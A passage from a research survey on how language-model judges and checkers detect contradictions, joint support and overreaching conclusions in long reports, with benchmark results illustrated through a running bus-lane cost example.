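| FEVER, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 32B | 83.9% | 99.8% | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 85.4% | 96.2% | 88.7% |

A single request usually removed the contradictions but often removed a lot of valid text too. QXR kept more of the valid text in most cases, though Opus 4.6 did slightly better on FEVER without QXR. Part of the difference may come from copying failures, because the single request required the model to copy out every claim it kept, while QXR's judge only had to output "consistent" or "inconsistent".

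These results provide little evidence about conflicts among three or more claims, like the one between the three costs. Every planted contradiction in VitaminC is between two claims, so a pairwise checker could in principle have found them all. The experiments didn't include a pairwise checker, on the grounds that it would take too many calls and couldn't certify a whole set. But checking every pair among 30 claims takes 435 calls, so the comparison would have been feasible, and it would have shown whether QXR beats the simpler method on the conflicts that both can find.

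### Training a model to score a whole set

QXR uses a general language model as its judge. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, instead trained a small model, RoBERTa-base, for this one task. It reads a whole set of statements at once and gives the set a number called its energy, which should be low for consistent sets and high for inconsistent ones. During training, the model compares a consistent set with an inconsistent one:

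loss = max(0, energy of the consistent set − energy of the inconsistent set + margin)

Training reduces the loss, which reaches zero when the inconsistent set's energy is higher than the consistent set's by at least the margin. Further comparisons teach the model degrees of inconsistency. For example, two inconsistent sets joined together should have higher energy than one. The model then classifies a set as inconsistent if its energy is above a cut-off.

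One test set contained questions and answers about pictures, with conflicts such as a desk that is brown in one answer and pink in another. The other contained sentences built from logical rules, including three-way conflicts such as "the train arrives at 8 or at 9", "it does not arrive at 8" and "it does not arrive at 9". Each score is the average of the F1 for consistent sets and the F1 for inconsistent ones. The energy model in this table was trained on both kinds of data.

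| Method | Picture questions | Logical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 92.6% | 71.0% |
| Energy model, pair by pair | 44.0% | 53.4% |
| Energy model, whole set | 96.9% | 94.1% |

In the picture questions, every inconsistent set contains two answers that directly contradict each other, so no conflict depends on combining three statements. Pairwise checking still did badly because it called too many consistent sets inconsistent. Checking the whole set at once helped even where the theorem about pairs doesn't apply.

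The energy model was also better at picking out the faulty statements: it identified exactly the right ones in 92.3% of the picture sets used for that test, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o.

However, the model didn't transfer well. When trained only on picture questions, it scored 43.2% on the logical sentences, about what it would get by giving every set the same verdict. Adding 200 training examples of logical sentences raised this to 72.7%. The sets were also short, with at most six question-and-answer pairs in each picture set, and the tests joined no more than four sets. A model that has to read everything in one pass may not have room for a long report.

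### Contradictions in long stories

Stories are useful for testing how well contradictions are found in longer texts, because a story can contradict itself regardless of what is true in the real world. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted plot holes in old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. A language model took a fact from the opening and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder, and people confirmed that the result contradicted itself. The test set has 207 such stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words.

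A system got credit for a flawed story only if it identified the conflicting sentences. Always answering "no error" scored 50%. A small model that compared every pair of sentences scored 4%, because many sentences that seem to conflict when read in isolation are compatible in context. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67%, or 68% when a second model call checked its answers. Students of English also scored 68%.

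The best model scored 53% on stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, while always answering "no error" would have scored 51%. Allowing reasoning models to reason for longer mostly didn't help. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

Sclar and colleagues also found that leaving something out can create a contradiction. In one story, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so in the summary the dragon chases the prince while asleep. Each remaining event was in the original, so a claim-by-claim check against the source could pass them all.

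In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions that models produced themselves, with none planted by the researchers. They asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had a judge model, o4-mini, extract suspicious passages and compare them. It found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in stories by GPT-5, 0.52 in stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than 3 in stories by the weakest models.

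The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found only 550 of 1,000 planted errors in a separate test, though 88% of its reports were correct. It also compares passages in pairs, so it is likely to miss conflicts that appear only when three passages are compared. Two professional novelists found just 171 of the same errors, so a single reading by a person is evidently a poor standard for judging whether a long text is consistent.

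Readers miss contradictions partly because the conflicting passages are far apart. When a story contradicted itself about geography or dates, the two passages were separated by about 30% of the story's length on average. In a 9,000-word story, that is roughly 2,700 words, so a checker that reads a few paragraphs at a time would not see both passages together.

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. *ConWriter* (2026), another study of long AI-written stories, reports that longer stories usually carry more risk of errors, but that errors per word do not rise steadily with length.

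### Quoting the sentences that conflict

A warning that a document contradicts itself is of little use unless it identifies the contradictory sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, test a method called redact-and-retry. A model reads the document and quotes any sentences that contradict each other. A program deletes those sentences and the model reads the document again, repeating both steps until the model finds no more. In the preferred version, the model then filters the list of quotations.

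The main test used 449 documents with one planted contradictory sentence each and 442 consistent documents. The documents averaged about 37 sentences. The next table gives GPT-4o's results on this set and on a second one, where each contradictory document joined two of the originals and so had two planted sentences.

| Method | Found the planted sentence | Sentences quoted per document flagged correctly | Found both, in documents with two |
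|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 53.6% | 2.1 | 0% |
| Redact and retry, no filter | 63.4% | 6.4 | 35.1% |
| Redact and retry, with filter | 57.1% | 2.3 | 5.4% |

Repeating the search clearly helped when there was more than one contradiction, but filtering the results removed most of that gain. The filter is given only the quoted sentences, without the surrounding document, which may be why it discards real contradictions.

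Deleting sentences can also hide overlapping conflicts. If the model quotes and removes the bus report's three costs, it can no longer find the second conflict, which involves the 25 dollar figure. QXR has less of this problem because it removes only enough claims to break the conflict.

False alarms were a bigger problem than the quotations. With one request, GPT-4o flagged 76% of the contradictory documents but 40% of the consistent ones. If one document in ten contradicted itself, more than four in five of the model's warnings would be wrong. Asking the model to review its own answer cut false alarms to 14%, but it then flagged only 67% of the contradictory documents.

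### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Wikipedia is too long to show a judge all at once, and it contains too many facts to compare every pair. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that starts from one fact and searches for others that might contradict it. It uses what it reads to choose its next search. It can also look up how two people or places with the same name differ, and ask for explanations of technical terms. Finally, it scores how likely a contradiction is, from 0 to 1.

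To estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, they ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23:

23 / 700 = 3.3%

The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, or 38 million to 122 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. The estimate is a lower bound because nobody checked whether CLAIRE had missed contradictions among the 656 facts it passed.

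Contradictions within Wikipedia also affect claim-by-claim checkers that use it as their reference. FActScore and FEVEROUS, a widely used set of fact-checking examples, both assume that their source doesn't contradict itself. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS conflict with something else in Wikipedia. For example, according to one article, a nobleman received the title Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table on another page put the title's creation 23 years earlier, so a checker's verdict could depend on which page its search returned.

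They also used CLAIRE to collect 955 facts, and people judged 331 of them inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. More than half of these inconsistencies were numerical, and 23% of all the inconsistencies involved numbers, often years, that differed by only one. On the test half of this collection, CLAIRE with GPT-4o reached an AUC-ROC of 75.1%, where guessing gets 50%. A simpler system that searched once and then judged everything it found got 73.0%.

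CLAIRE seems more useful for helping people find contradictions than for deciding on its own whether something is one. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary articles.

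### Mismatches between text, figures and tables

In a scientific paper, a claim in the text may conflict with a bar in a chart or a number in a table. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collected real cases by searching 18,009 peer reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A manual check of the papers yielded 384 mismatches in 353 papers. Mismatches within a single figure were the most common (23.7%), followed by those between a figure and the text (21.9%).

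They tested 21 models with multiple-choice questions that asked what the mismatch was, how to fix it, or which two elements conflicted. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 did best, averaging 53.9%. The next table shows how often the two strongest models identified the mismatch, depending on how much of the paper they were given.

| Model | Only the conflicting parts | The whole page | The whole paper |
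|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |

Poor legibility may explain part of the drop, because the models saw whole papers as five large collages of page images. But the task was easier than a real search, since the models were told that there was a mismatch and given four descriptions to choose from.

The wording of the options also made a large difference. When they were in ordinary English, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 61.2% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues therefore rewrote the options in a uniform data format, which reduced this to 37.8%. That is still above chance, so even the lower scores may overstate how well the models understood the mismatches.

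Eight researchers answered a small sample of the questions in ordinary English. They got 77.5% right when they saw only the conflicting parts and 65.0% when they had the whole paper. People also have trouble finding the two conflicting parts in a long document.

### False alarms from dates, scopes and definitions

Almost half of the facts that CLAIRE flagged in its random sample were not confirmed as contradictions. Many false alarms come from comparing claims about different things. The bus report says that yearly trips were 4.0 million before the lane opened and 4.4 million afterwards. If the program that splits the report into claims drops "before" and "afterwards", it produces two claims that can't both be true, even though both figures in the report are correct.

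Semnani and colleagues describe several other causes. CLAIRE confused people with the same name, treated harmless rounding as a conflict, and mistook an album's Japanese title and its English translation for different names. It also sometimes confused beliefs with facts. For example, "Alice believes the Earth is flat" and "Bob believes the Earth is round" can both be true. In stories, models made similar mistakes about bluffing characters and magic in fairy tales.

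Differences in definition are harder to deal with. A city might count a journey with one change of bus as one trip, while the bus operator counts it as two. Their totals would differ without either being wrong, but a report that used both without explaining the difference would mislead its readers. Semnani and colleagues classed 10.6% of their confirmed inconsistencies as differences of definition or interpretation. They also list legitimate differences between scholars among CLAIRE's false alarms, so whether a difference counts as an inconsistency depends partly on the annotators.

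A checker can avoid many of these mistakes by keeping the date, place, unit and source with each claim. It should be stricter about explanations that it supplies itself, because it can reconcile almost any two figures by supposing that one covers a wider area or an earlier year. For example, the bus report's costs would fit if the 5 million dollars included signals on a neighbouring street, but the city's accounts would need to support that explanation before anyone relied on it.

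### Why a consistent text can still be false

A consistency check compares claims only with each other, so a completely invented report can pass it. Removing a contradiction doesn't make a text true either. If the bus project cost 11 million dollars, deleting the cost of the signals would leave a consistent report with the wrong total and remove the only sign of the error.

Removing as few claims as possible can preserve errors. Suppose three passages repeat an outdated budget and one gives the final cost. The smallest repair deletes the final cost, because that removes one passage instead of three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* warns that automatic removal may suppress valid or minority evidence. It suggests weighting each claim so that QXR tends to remove the less reliable ones, but the experiments didn't test this. Showing readers the conflicting claims with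 their sources would be safer than silently deleting one.

None of these checks would find a contradiction in the bus report's causal argument. It claims that the city cut fares, the lane opened, trips rose, and the lane caused the rise, and all four claims could be true together. They would be just as consistent if the last claim were that the fare cut had caused the rise.

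## What counts as support when no single document states the claim?

Several documents can together entail a claim that none of them states. Whether a checker counts such a claim as supported depends on its scoring rule and on whether its judge model is given the documents together. The judge must also combine them correctly, and in tests models often failed to do this even when given the relevant facts.

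### Two documents and a division

Joint support is support that several pieces of evidence give together and none gives alone. The bus report's figure of 25 dollars per added yearly trip has support of this kind. A city paper gives the cost, the bus operator gives the trip counts, and a subtraction and a division give the figure. A checker has to test:

- each input against its own source
- whether the inputs concern the same thing and matching periods
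- the operation that combines them

Testing each input is ordinary claim-by-claim checking. Checking that the inputs match is harder, because each number can be correct in its own document and still not belong in the calculation. If the operator began, between the two years, to count a change of bus as a second trip, part of the rise of 400,000 would come from the new counting method rather than from more travel. Similarly, the 10 million dollars pays for signals as well as the lane, so it is not the cost of the lane alone.

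The periods differ too, because the city pays the 10 million dollars once while the added trips recur every year. If the rise lasted ten years, the project would cost 2.50 dollars per added trip, so dropping the word "yearly" from the claim would make it wrong by a factor of ten.

A calculation can use the wrong operation even when the arithmetic is correct. Dividing the cost by all 4.4 million trips gives $2.27, which is the project's cost per yearly trip, counting both old and new trips.

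### Extra sources can add risk

Joint support is easy to confuse with corroboration, in which several sources each support the same claim. A second independent source that gives the same trip count makes that count more likely to be right. The city paper and the operator don't corroborate each other in this way, because they supply different figures and the calculation needs both. If the cost and the counts are each 95% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is only about 90%.

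Several citations may also lead back to one source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a check of the final answer. Of these, 33.2% cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source, and another 12.5% ignored a conflict among the sources the assistant had retrieved.

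A checker that only counts independent sources can't tell corroboration from joint support. The 25 dollar figure relies on two independent sources, but an error in either one makes it wrong.

### How the scoring rule decides the verdict

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, score a report by pairing each claim with each source it cites. A judge model gives a pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If a claim cites several sources, the judge compares it with each one separately. The report's score is an average:

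average support = sum of the pair scores / number of pairs

Suppose a report has eight claims that each cite one fully supporting source. It also has the sentence "The 10 million dollar project cost 25 dollars per added yearly trip," which cites the city paper and the operator's counts. Neither document contains the 25 dollar figure, so both claim-source pairs should score 0 at best, and the average falls from 1 to 0.8. If the judge gives both pairs −1, the average falls to 0.6. Deleting the two citations would bring it back to 1, because a claim without citations forms no pairs.

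Fan and colleagues tested four commercial deep research systems in 2025 and found full support for 55% to 71% of pairs. Some of the other pairs may come from claims that several documents support only when combined, but the scores don't separate those claims from invented ones.

Other evaluations use different rules. *DeepTRACE* (2025) counts a statement as unsupported if no single listed source supports it. *InsightRAG* (2026) also compares a claim with one paper at a time, but its reported support rate includes partial support. *Dr.Credit* (2026) gives the judge all the cited sources together and requires direct support for every factual part of the claim. *CompareDR* allows joint evidence.

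| Rule | Probable verdict on the 25 dollar sentence |
|---|---|
| Each source alone, full support needed | Unsupported |
| Each source alone, partial support is enough | Supported |
| All sources together, direct support needed for every part | Partly supported |
| All sources together, arithmetic allowed | Supported |

The rule in the second row gives the right verdict for a bad reason. It would also accept "40 dollars per added yearly trip", because the city paper still supports the 10 million dollar figure.

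The third row shows that giving the judge every source may not be enough. Dr.Credit's instructions include the example of a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised 10 million dollars, with one source for each half. Together, those sources state the whole claim, so no reasoning is needed. But no source states the 25 dollars, so a judge that requires direct support should reject that part even when it has both documents.

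CompareDR also gives each claim two verdicts, one based only on the sources the report cited and one based on all the evidence available. Its instructions forbid the judge from using additional sources to upgrade the first verdict. A reader can therefore see when a figure is correct but the report cited the wrong documents for it.

### Finding sources for a claim that cites none

Derived claims often have no citation of their own, because the writer cited the inputs earlier. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for deep research reports, deal with this by having a language model find the earlier sentences that a claim depends on. The claim then inherits their citations:

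sources to check = the claim's own citations + the citations of the sentences it depends on

In the bus report, the sentence about 25 dollars would inherit the city paper from the sentence about cost and the operator's statistics from the sentence about trips. A missing link is more serious than a wrong one, as it is with premise lists. A wrong link does little harm here because an inherited source is only a candidate, and the judge still has to find support in it.

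The sources an inference inherits from earlier claims may not be enough to support it. In Han and colleagues' example, a report cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. It later says, without a citation, that the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need. This inference inherits the source on efficiency, but it also needs a premise about land, for example that a farm would need fewer panels to produce the same power. A strict judge might reject the inference because the source doesn't mention land.

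To save money, Han and colleagues show the judge only the passages that seem relevant to a claim. The checker's F1 was 87.3% with this shortcut and 91.6% with the full documents. The shortcut could be riskier for derived claims, whose inputs may share few words with the conclusion.

Before checking claims against sources, DEER sorts them into six types and leaves out three, which cover structural, internal and otherwise unverifiable statements. The sorting model separated checkable claims from the rest with an F1 of only 79%, so some derived claims may never be checked.

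### Separate paths for stated and inferred claims

*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) checks a summary against its source document, using different methods for claims that the source states and claims that need inference. GPT-4o splits the summary into claims that stay close to its original sentences, then classifies each as "extractive", "inferential" or unverifiable. A passage in the source directly supports or refutes an extractive claim, while an inferential claim needs reasoning over the source. The system ignores unverifiable claims, such as opinions.

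Two small models check each extractive claim, and the system rejects the claim only if both classify it as unsupported. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o first collects facts that could support or refute it. It can use common knowledge, such as arithmetic and dates, but not facts about the summary's subject that are missing from the source. For example, if the source states that a chemist first synthesised aspirin in 1897, GPT-4o can use the current year to calculate that this happened over a century ago.

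The language model gives a verdict based on those facts. It then writes out the reasoning in the numbered format of Ling and colleagues' Natural Program and checks it step by step, which can change the verdict. The summary passes only if every verifiable claim in it passes.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts. The first column of figures averages the results across five test sets. The second is for WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia in which 58% of the smaller claims were inferential.

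| Method | Average of five sets | WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| HalluTree, both paths | 74.6% | 83.7% |
| HalluTree, every claim treated as inferential | 72.6% | 83.0% |
| HalluTree, every claim treated as extractive | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o with one request | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Using both paths worked better on average than using either one alone, although Bespoke-MiniCheck did better still. Using both paths beat Bespoke-MiniCheck by 0.7 percentage points on WiCE, but that lead is too small to mean much with 358 examples. It is also unclear how much of the overall gain comes from handling inferences better, because treating every claim as extractive lowered the score by 10 points on a set of news summaries where only 2.1% of claims were inferential.

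Sorting errors matter because each path checks for a different kind of evidence. If the system sorted the 25 dollar claim as extractive, the small models would look for a passage that matches the claim and probably reject the claim. The inferential group also includes plain facts that the source omits. In the paper's worked example, a claim that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus aircraft is sorted as inferential but fails because the source doesn't describe the fleet.

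The inferential path is also deliberately lenient. Its instructions tell the judge not to be "pedantic" and to refute only what is clearly refutable. This reduces false alarms about reasonable paraphrases but could let through a conclusion like the bus report's causal claim, which is plausible but lacks a premise.

### Checking every part of a claim

A checker can also fail by testing only the easiest part of a claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, start from a strict rule:

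accept a claim only if, for every part of it, some set of evidence entails that part

The set can contain several pieces of evidence, so the rule allows joint support. A claim without support fails, even if nothing contradicts it. Liu and colleagues suspected that models instead take a shortcut by checking the most prominent part of a claim and accepting the whole claim if that part holds. The most prominent part is the one the evidence addresses most directly, without any need to combine pieces of evidence.

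Older tests can't reveal this shortcut. Their false claims usually come from changing something prominent, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A model that checks only that part will reject the claim, just like a model that checks everything.

Liu and colleagues therefore built false claims whose prominent parts are true. They started with a true claim and its source, which was a clinical trial report, a table or a chart. GPT-5-mini then wrote a three-layer graph:

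1. five observations that can be read directly from the source
2. three statements of context, each combining at least two observations
3. three interpretations, each combining at least two statements of context

The model corrupted one statement in the second or third layer and wrote a claim that followed from the corrupted version. All the observations stayed true. In one example, a chart shows how well two image-recognition models perform at nine levels of noise. At one level, the better model leads by about 0.15 points. The false claim is that it has this lead at that level and a similar lead across most of the chart. To reject the claim, a checker has to compare the two lines at several noise levels.

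One of the researchers checked the 685 generated claims and kept 583. The next table shows how often three of the models rejected false claims, first the ordinary kind and then the new kind. The last column shows how often they accepted true claims about charts.

| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts | True chart claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% | 55.9% |
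| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% | 75.6% |

All eight commercial models in the main comparison did worse on the new claims with every kind of source. The drops were largest for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts. GPT-5.4 declined less, but it also rejected 44% of the true chart claims, so part of its advantage came from rejecting more claims overall.

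Stricter instructions to Gemini had the same effect. Liu and colleagues told it to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part, and in one version also told it to list the parts first. Gemini caught more of the new false claims but rejected more true ones, and it still did worse on the new false claims than on ordinary false ones. Training a small model on such examples also made it reject more claims without improving its reasoning.

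Some of the drop may come from overlooking a single detail rather than failing to combine several. The instructions for generating false claims ruled out any that a single sentence could refute, but one of the published examples breaks this rule. Its false claim says that women can join a trial regardless of their background, while one line of the eligibility criteria limits the trial to Japanese women.

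### Supplying the facts and supplying their combination

To find out why models accepted these claims, Liu and colleagues gave eight models increasing amounts of help. They always provided the whole source, and added either nothing, the observations, the observations and the statements of context, or the full graph with the correct interpretations.

The observations alone did not reliably help. Accuracy on the new false claims stayed about the same for trial reports, rose slightly for tables and fell for charts. Adding the statements of context, which combine those observations, raised accuracy for all three kinds of source. With the full graph, accuracy was close to perfect on trial reports and tables, but on charts it only returned to its original level.

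Listing the facts for the model made little difference, which suggests that finding them wasn't the main difficulty. The near-perfect scores with the full graph are less informative because the graph included the correct conclusion, so the model only had to notice that the claim differed from it.

In the bus report, the cost and the two trip counts would correspond to the observations. The context would correspond to a sentence saying that trips rose by 400,000 a year and that the project's whole cost is the right amount to divide by that number. A checker could test each such intermediate statement before judging the final claim, but it would have to write the statements itself, whereas the experiment supplied them.

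The experiment tested only how models combine information from a single source. Each model had one report excerpt, table or chart, and never had to search for a second document or decide whether two publishers used the same definition.

### When the evidence is spread across many papers

Checking a deep research report also requires finding the evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and programs can check claims from such reports against the scientific literature. They labelled a sentence as supported only if every part of it was supported.

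In a pilot study of real reports, errors arose at three stages. Collection errors include citing a source that doesn't exist or is irrelevant. Analysis errors occur when the writer misreads evidence or combines it wrongly, for example by reversing cause and effect or merging two separate facts. Generalisation errors occur when the writer extends a finding beyond its evidence or drops a qualifier. It would be a generalisation error to use the bus report's figure to say that bus lanes in general cost 25 dollars per added yearly trip, even though the calculation is correct.

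Huang and colleagues altered real sentences to introduce errors of these kinds and hid them among the claims that specialists had to check. The specialists, doctoral-level researchers judging reports on topics within their own published fields, labelled only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Of the 143 planted claims in the test set, 120 were false and 23 were true. If the score counts only supported against unsupported, calling every claim unsupported would have scored about 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many false claims.

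The specialists did much better when they could review an AI agent's work. When the agent disagreed with the current label, it presented its evidence and the specialist decided which case was stronger. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The agents also became stronger from one audit to the next.

The gains in the first audit came from specialists adopting the agent's correct answers. On 28% of the planted claims, the specialist was initially wrong and the agent right, and the specialist switched to the right answer in four-fifths of those cases. Wrong agents misled specialists on only 2.8% of the claims. But on 11.2%, both were initially wrong, and none of those labels improved. An audit like this can resolve a disagreement between specialist and agent, but it won't find an error that both have missed.

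Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and searches broadly for relevant papers. It then asks detailed questions about each paper and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. The table compares it with three other systems, all using GPT-4.1. SAFE and FIRE match claims with short search results, while GPT-Researcher is a deep research system that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking.

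| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

SAFE rejected most of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues say such failures occur because the evidence in a paper is often scattered, so no single passage states the claim. GPT-Researcher accepted almost all the supported claims but also many unsupported ones, because it treated loosely related text as support. DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5.

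The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because it was the agent in the second and third audits and so helped set the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the agents that contribute to it. On two outside test sets, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 82% to 85% of the existing labels, which is some evidence that its accuracy doesn't come only from having helped label its own benchmark. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related claims together cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

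DeepFact-Eval gives a verdict and reasons for each claim, but the benchmark doesn't score the inference steps separately, so a correct verdict could rest on a poor argument.

### Recording how each claim came about

Checking a derived claim would be easier if the writer had recorded its inputs. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that deep research systems keep such a record for every claim. An ordinary log lists the searches and pages a system used. W3C PROV, a general standard for recording the origins of data, covers which activity produced which output from which inputs. Neither shows how the evidence supports a particular conclusion.

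The proposed record is a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims. For the 25 dollar figure, it could contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source 1 | City paper, the passage giving 10 million dollars, date of retrieval |
| Source 2 | Operator's statistics, the passage giving 4.0 and 4.4 million trips, date of retrieval |
| Reasoning | Deduction from sources 1 and 2: 10,000,000 / (4,400,000 − 4,000,000) = 25, and the model that made it |
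| Claim | The project cost 25 dollars per added yearly trip, and where this appears in the report |

Links between entries show whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. If the city later corrected the project's cost, a program could follow the links to find every claim that needs recalculating. A reader could also repeat the division without searching for the inputs.

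Rasheed and colleagues propose several measures of such records, including these two:

coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims

soundness = claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim / all claim–source pairs

The 25 dollar claim has a complete path, so it counts fully towards coverage. But soundness compares the claim with each cited source separately, and neither source entails it. A correct and fully recorded calculation would therefore add two failures to the score, the same problem as in Fan and colleagues' method. Testing each reasoning entry against all its inputs together would avoid this.

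Complete coverage also doesn't show that the system understood its sources. *AskChem* (2026), a search system for chemistry papers, stores a verbatim quotation and the source paper's identifier with every claim, so every claim in its index is traceable. Some claims may still misinterpret their sources, according to the *AskChem* paper. Similarly, a record could quote the 10 million dollars exactly without showing that the amount includes the signals.

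Another weakness of the reasoning entry is that a language model can write a plausible derivation after arriving at the claim. The derivation can still be valid, and a reader can check it, but it isn't reliable evidence of how the system reached its conclusion.

Evidence that the system ignored is harder to recover from any record. Rasheed and colleagues want records to include contradictions between sources, but the fare cut does not contradict anything in the bus report. The fare cut would appear beside the causal claim only if someone had recognised it as another possible explanation for the rise in trips.

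## Do judges notice when a report or paper concludes more than its evidence shows?

Judge models notice some conclusions that are stronger or broader than the evidence allows, but they miss many. They often agree with people about which of two reports is better, but a judge can pick the better report without noticing the faulty inference in the other. Tests with known faults are more informative. In one such test on whole papers, the only errors that every system missed were those made by removing something from the text.

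### The parts of an ordinary argument

A grader can use Toulmin's scheme, the source of the term "warrant", to look for five parts of an argument one by one. The bus report's causal argument has only two of them.

| Part | What it contributes | In the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The lane caused the rise in trips |
| Grounds | The facts offered in support | Trips rose from 4.0 to 4.4 million after the lane opened |
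| Warrant | The reason the grounds support the claim | Missing; it could be that trips would not have risen this much without the lane |
| Qualifier | How strongly or widely the claim holds | Missing; it could be "probably" or "in part" |
| Rebuttal | A circumstance in which the claim would fail | Missing; it could be that lower fares brought in the extra passengers |

The scheme suits arguments whose grounds support a claim without entailing it because, unlike standard logic, it has a place for exceptions. The fare cut raises a rebuttal. The writer can either answer it with evidence, such as trip counts from comparable routes, or weaken the claim to "the lane may have contributed to the rise", which the existing grounds support.

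The scheme doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so the grader still has to decide. A claim that a city will use to plan a $10 million project needs more evidence than a passing remark about the same lane.

### Rubrics written for each pair of reports

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the reasoning in deep research reports. It covers only how a report uses its facts, not whether they are true. Annotators compare two reports on the same question along eight dimensions, the last three from Toulmin's scheme. The final column shows how well annotators agreed on each dimension, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

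| Dimension | What annotators compare | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | Whether the report takes a clear position on the question | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Whether each section has a role in the overall argument | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Whether definitions, premises and numbers fit together | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction and transition | Whether the report explains new ideas before using them | 0.76 |
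| Local coherence | Whether neighbouring passages build on each other | 0.68 |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Whether specific evidence supports the main claims | 0.78 |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | Whether the report explains why its evidence supports its conclusions | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Whether conclusions allow for uncertainty and alternatives | 0.74 |

In one real example of a missing warrant, a market report stated that growth in the biomedical industry had increased demand for devices that break open cells. It didn't explain which kinds of laboratory work were growing or why they would need more of these devices. The claim may well be true, but readers can't check the step from industry growth to higher demand.

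Such judgements depend on the question, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes a separate rubric for every pair of reports and every dimension. Each rubric has a question to answer, pointers to the relevant passages, and examples of good and bad reasoning. For two reports on the bus lane, the question might be which one better explains why the lane, rather than the lower fares, accounts for the rise. Three trained annotators then each choose a winner or call a tie, and the majority decides.

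Zhao and colleagues tested the rubrics on 200 pairs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that annotators sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| What annotators were given | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| Fixed definitions of the eight dimensions | 78.7% | 0.67 |
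| A rubric for each pair | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Kappa nearly doubled, although observed agreement rose by only 12 percentage points. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 53% without a rubric and 37% with a rubric for each pair. Without a rubric, annotators must have favoured the same verdict more often, so more of their agreement could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the fixed definitions, and tailoring the rubrics to each pair added little.

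Annotators can agree more without judging better. If a rubric points them all to the same passages, they will tend to agree about those passages, but they could all miss a fault that the rubric leaves out. Even with the tailored rubrics, agreement stayed low on internal consistency, which covers conflicts like the one between the three bus costs. Readers often miss such conflicts in long texts.

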